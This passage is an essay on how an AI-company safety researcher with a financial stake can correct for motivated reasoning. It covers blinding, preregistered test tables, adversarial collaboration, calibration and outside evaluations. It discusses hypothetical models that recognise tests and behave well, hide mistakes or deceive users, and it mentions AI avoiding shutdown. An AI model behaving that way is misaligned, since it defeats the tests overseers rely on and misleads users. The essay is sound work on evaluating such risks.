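If the model had failed, Ruth would have objected that the office jobs looked artificial and that the model might have realised it was in a test. The same flaw makes a pass weaker evidence too, because a deceptive model that recognises a test will behave well. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the model recognised the test, an unsafe model would pass 58 per cent of the time instead of 17. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1.7, and Ruth should be 84 per cent sure that the model is safe.

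Given her prior, Ruth can reasonably be somewhat more suspicious of a failure than of a pass, but the flaw in the test's design is equally real whichever result it produced. Considering the opposite works against motivated reasoning about evidence she already has, but it gives her no information about tests whose results she never saw.

### Galef's thought experiments

The writer Julia Galef suggests several similar exercises in *The Scout Mindset* (2021). In the double standard test, people ask whether they would judge someone else the same way. Ruth imagines a rival using one test with simulated office jobs to justify releasing a model, and realises she would call the release reckless.

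In the conformity test, people imagine that everyone around them has changed their mind, and ask themselves whether they would still hold their view. If Ruth pictures her whole team calling for a delay and finds that she would join them, much of her confidence must come from the team. That may be reasonable, because her colleagues know things she doesn't, but she should find out what those things are. As well as checking for motivated reasoning, the test helps her notice when she is relying on a group whose members joined because they already agreed.

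Galef presents these as thought experiments, and there is little direct evidence that they make beliefs more accurate. Ruth's bias may also affect how she imagines the answers. She could make the double standard test more demanding by asking a colleague to remove the company names from extracts of several safety reports before she grades them.

Blinding means keeping researchers from knowing which samples they are testing. According to Drug Discovery and Development's *Scientists Exaggerate Results Without Blind Trials, Study Claims* (2015), Australian biologists reviewed published experiments and found that results were 27 per cent stronger without blinding. The blinded experiments may also have been better in other ways, so blinding might not account for the whole difference.

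### Deciding in advance what would change one's mind

People who want a particular conclusion can often hold on to it by changing their standards after they see the evidence. To prevent this, before the next test begins, Ruth can write down what each possible result would mean, much as medical researchers do when they register a trial. Her team plans to give the model 100 new tasks, and she prepares this table.

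| Mistakes the model hides | Chance if safe | Chance if unsafe | Overall chance | Ruth's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | 62% | 95% |
| One or two | 25% | 30% | 26% | 81% |
| Three or more | 5% | 50% | 12% | 34% |

Ruth can use the last column to check her reasoning. If she multiplies each figure by the overall chance of the corresponding result and adds up the answers, she should get her current confidence of 84 per cent. If she expects every possible result to make her more confident, she should be more confident already. A result should make her more confident only if another possible result would make her less confident.

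She also writes that she will recommend release only if she ends up more than 90 per cent sure. She then gives a colleague a dated copy, because people tend to misremember their past in convenient ways.

Registering tests in advance works against motivated reasoning, including stopping as soon as the evidence looks good. It also exposes selective reporting if the company commits to reporting every test it runs. The best evidence for this method still comes from comparing heart trials before and after registration, and it is unknown whether the method improves judgements about AI models.

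### Working with an opponent

Ruth chose the percentages in her table, so her stake may have affected them too. She could choose them with someone who thinks the model is dangerous. Scientists who disagree sometimes do something similar in an adversarial collaboration, in which they design a study together to test their competing predictions.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found them harder than ordinary research but thought the results were of high quality. About 34 per cent said that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they hadn't, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". These are probably the more successful cases, since nobody who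 had abandoned a collaboration replied.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of the cruxes had to be answerable by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

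The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. In odds, the worried group's median went from 333 times the sceptics' to 208 times. The debate did not cause all of this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

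Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle. They also largely agreed that AI would become powerful. The median estimate in both groups was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants thought of the many species that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also put less trust in arguments with many theoretical steps.

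One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. Another informative crux was whether participants' own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mainly because trusted peers would do so only if they had learned something important, but people who simply conform to their peers would also rate this crux as informative.

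The project can't show how much of the disagreement came from participants' stakes. The institute chose people because they disagreed, and it found the worried participants through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work. Two unbiased groups with sufficiently different priors could also have debated for eight weeks and barely changed their views.

Ruth's opponent is Martin, a former colleague who now works at a nonprofit and is 40 per cent sure that the model is safe. He signs a confidentiality agreement, helps to write the 100 tasks and, after some argument, accepts the percentages in her table. The model hides two mistakes. Ruth's confidence falls from 84 to 81 per cent, and Martin's from 40 to 36.

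They still disagree, but they now know that this is because of what they believed before the test. Ruth's first reaction was that two hidden mistakes in 100 tasks was rather good, but she had already written that this result would leave her short of the 90 per cent she required.

### Keeping score

Ruth may never find out whether 81 per cent was the right figure, but she can score her forecasts on related questions that resolve quickly, such as whether outside testers will find a serious new fault within a month of a release. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes score worst. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

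Suppose Ruth gives each of 20 claims a 90 per cent chance of being true, and only 14 turn out to be true. If her forecasts were well calibrated and the claims were independent, she would do that badly only about one time in 90. She is almost certainly overconfident, but her shares in her company may not be the reason. To find out, she can record beside each forecast which answer would be better for the company. If she is overconfident about good news for the company but not about bad news, general overconfidence can't explain the pattern.

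A good score on such questions won't prove that Ruth is right about catastrophe, since short-term accuracy had almost no relation to long-term views in the 2022 forecasting tournament. But the group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Ruth could therefore collect her colleagues' forecasts privately and take the median. This would reduce errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone at the company shares.

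### Separating one's own view from other people's

Six of Ruth's colleagues are 95 per cent sure that the model is safe. She respects them, so she might raise her own figure from 81 to 86 per cent. If she tells her managers only the higher figure, they will count her colleagues' opinions twice, once directly and once through her. She should report that she is 81 per cent sure based on the evidence she has examined herself, and 86 per cent sure after allowing for what her colleagues think.

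Keeping the two figures apart guards against filtered evidence, because other people can see how much new information Ruth is adding. It also helps prevent a cascade in which everyone repeats the first few opinions. These are good theoretical reasons, but there is little evidence on whether people who report both figures make better decisions.

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to imply that people should not need two figures. If rational people have the same priors, and each knows the others' conclusions and that the others are rational, they can't keep disagreeing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that this may not help in practice, mainly because real people rarely start with the same priors.

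The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several groups can take a risky step alone. The most optimistic group will then take it, even if all the others correctly judge it too dangerous. Suppose five companies each have an unsafe model, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of mistaking its model for a safe one. The chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

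Bidders in an auction have a similar problem, because the winner is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. Rational bidders allow for this by bidding less. In the same way, Ruth can ask herself how safe she would think the model was if she knew that every other company with a similar one had decided to hold it back.

### Measuring instead of asking

People can badly misjudge their own work even when they have just finished it. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial at METR in which 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task.

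Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and experts in machine learning 38 per cent.

AI has improved so much since early 2025 that the slowdown result is out of date. The programmers' mistake is still instructive because they were wrong about whether AI had helped them at all. METR paid them by the hour, so they had no obvious financial reason to overrate AI. They had to judge how long each task would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe directly. Ruth makes the same kind of judgement when she says that a safety measure has made a model less deceptive.

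METR's later work shows that selection can also distort measurements. In a second trial, ten of the original programmers were 18 per cent faster with AI and 47 new ones were 4 per cent faster, but chance could explain either result. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the true speed-up was probably larger, but that the trial could not show by how much.

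When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR's best guess is that they remembered the first trial and corrected for the bias it had shown, which would be an encouraging example of people learning from evidence. But they may have corrected too much, or AI may be less useful for their kind of work.

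METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so that nobody can hold back the tasks where AI helps most. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make AI training code run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot used a single task and compared one AI model with another, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

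Ruth can use the same approach on a belief that supports her 81 per cent. Her team thinks that the company's reviewers would catch most deceptive answers after release. She could mix 50 answers that she knows to be deceptive into the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they find, rather than ask them how good they are. The team's hopes would not affect the count. If the reviewers find 30, two in five got through.

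### Getting help from informed outsiders

Ruth won't learn what evidence her company has left out through careful reasoning and measurement alone. She could talk every month with someone who left the company and someone who turned down a job there, and ask each what evidence she has most likely missed. Zarkesh gave his former colleagues at Anthropic similar advice. Confidentiality limits only what Ruth can say in these conversations.

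Outsiders can help more if the company gives them inside access. In 2026 a METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests.

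Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore knew which parts of the assessment they had to take on trust.

An outside evaluation may also leave out the question someone most needs to answer. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not assess whether the model was aligned. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The same terms applied when METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2. If Ruth's company published a similar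 evaluation of its new model, it would give her no reason to be more confident that the model won't deceive its users.

### Changing the stake itself

Ruth could also try to reduce her stake. She can't sell or donate shares she doesn't own yet, but she could promise to give them away later. She would then have less to gain personally, but if she cares about the charity, she will still want the shares to rise. Selling the shares once she owns them would remove that motive, but her loyalty to the company could still bias her. The agents on a flat fee took their client's side even though they had no money at stake.

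Before changing anything, she should work out how her shares could affect her decision. If a delay would reduce the company's value by 2 per cent, her $2 million in shares would lose $40,000. But if recommending a delay would raise her chance of losing her job before the shares vest by 10 percentage points, she would lose $200,000 on average. On these figures, her fear of dismissal is a stronger source of bias than the share price.

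If Ruth has enough savings to live on for a year, she can risk annoying her managers or resign, although she would still lose the shares. Her company could help more by promising that safety staff will keep their shares if it dismisses them after they give an unwelcome warning. These measures would make it easier for Ruth to say what she believes, and might also reduce her motive to believe something more convenient.

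Ruth could instead recuse herself, as judges do when they have a conflict of interest. She would hand over her test results and let someone without shares make the recommendation. But almost everyone who understands the model well probably has shares too. The company might ask an outside panel to question Ruth about the evidence and then decide, which would use her knowledge without relying on her verdict. No experiment has shown how much any of these changes would improve the judgement of AI company staff.

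### Correcting too far

Someone who suspects a bias has to guess how large it is, and can easily guess too high. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty and Wegener, 1993) discusses earlier studies in which people apparently tried to remove an influence from their judgement and ended up biased in the opposite direction. Ruth might do the same by adopting the gloomier view to prove that the company hasn't swayed her.

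Pessimism about AI also has rewards. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd mentions that people are attached to seeing themselves as farsighted or "willing to look doom in the face". Martin and his friends might also think better of Ruth if she agreed with them. She should therefore apply the double standard test to alarming evidence as well, and ask whether she would accept an equally weak experiment if its result were reassuring.

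She can also calculate what a correction implies. If she thinks her shares have doubled her odds that the model is safe, she should halve those odds, which would take her from 81 to 68 per cent. Going down to 50 per cent would imply that her shares had multiplied her odds by more than 4. Even halving the odds may be too much, because she has already dropped from 95 to 84 per cent by correcting a mistake that her shares may have caused, and she could be correcting for the same mistake twice.

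Ruth also doesn't need to be more pessimistic to give cautious advice. If she is 81 per cent confident that the model is safe, she still sees a 19 per cent chance that it will deceive its users in ways that could cause serious harm. She can tell her managers that it is probably safe and still advise them not to release it yet.
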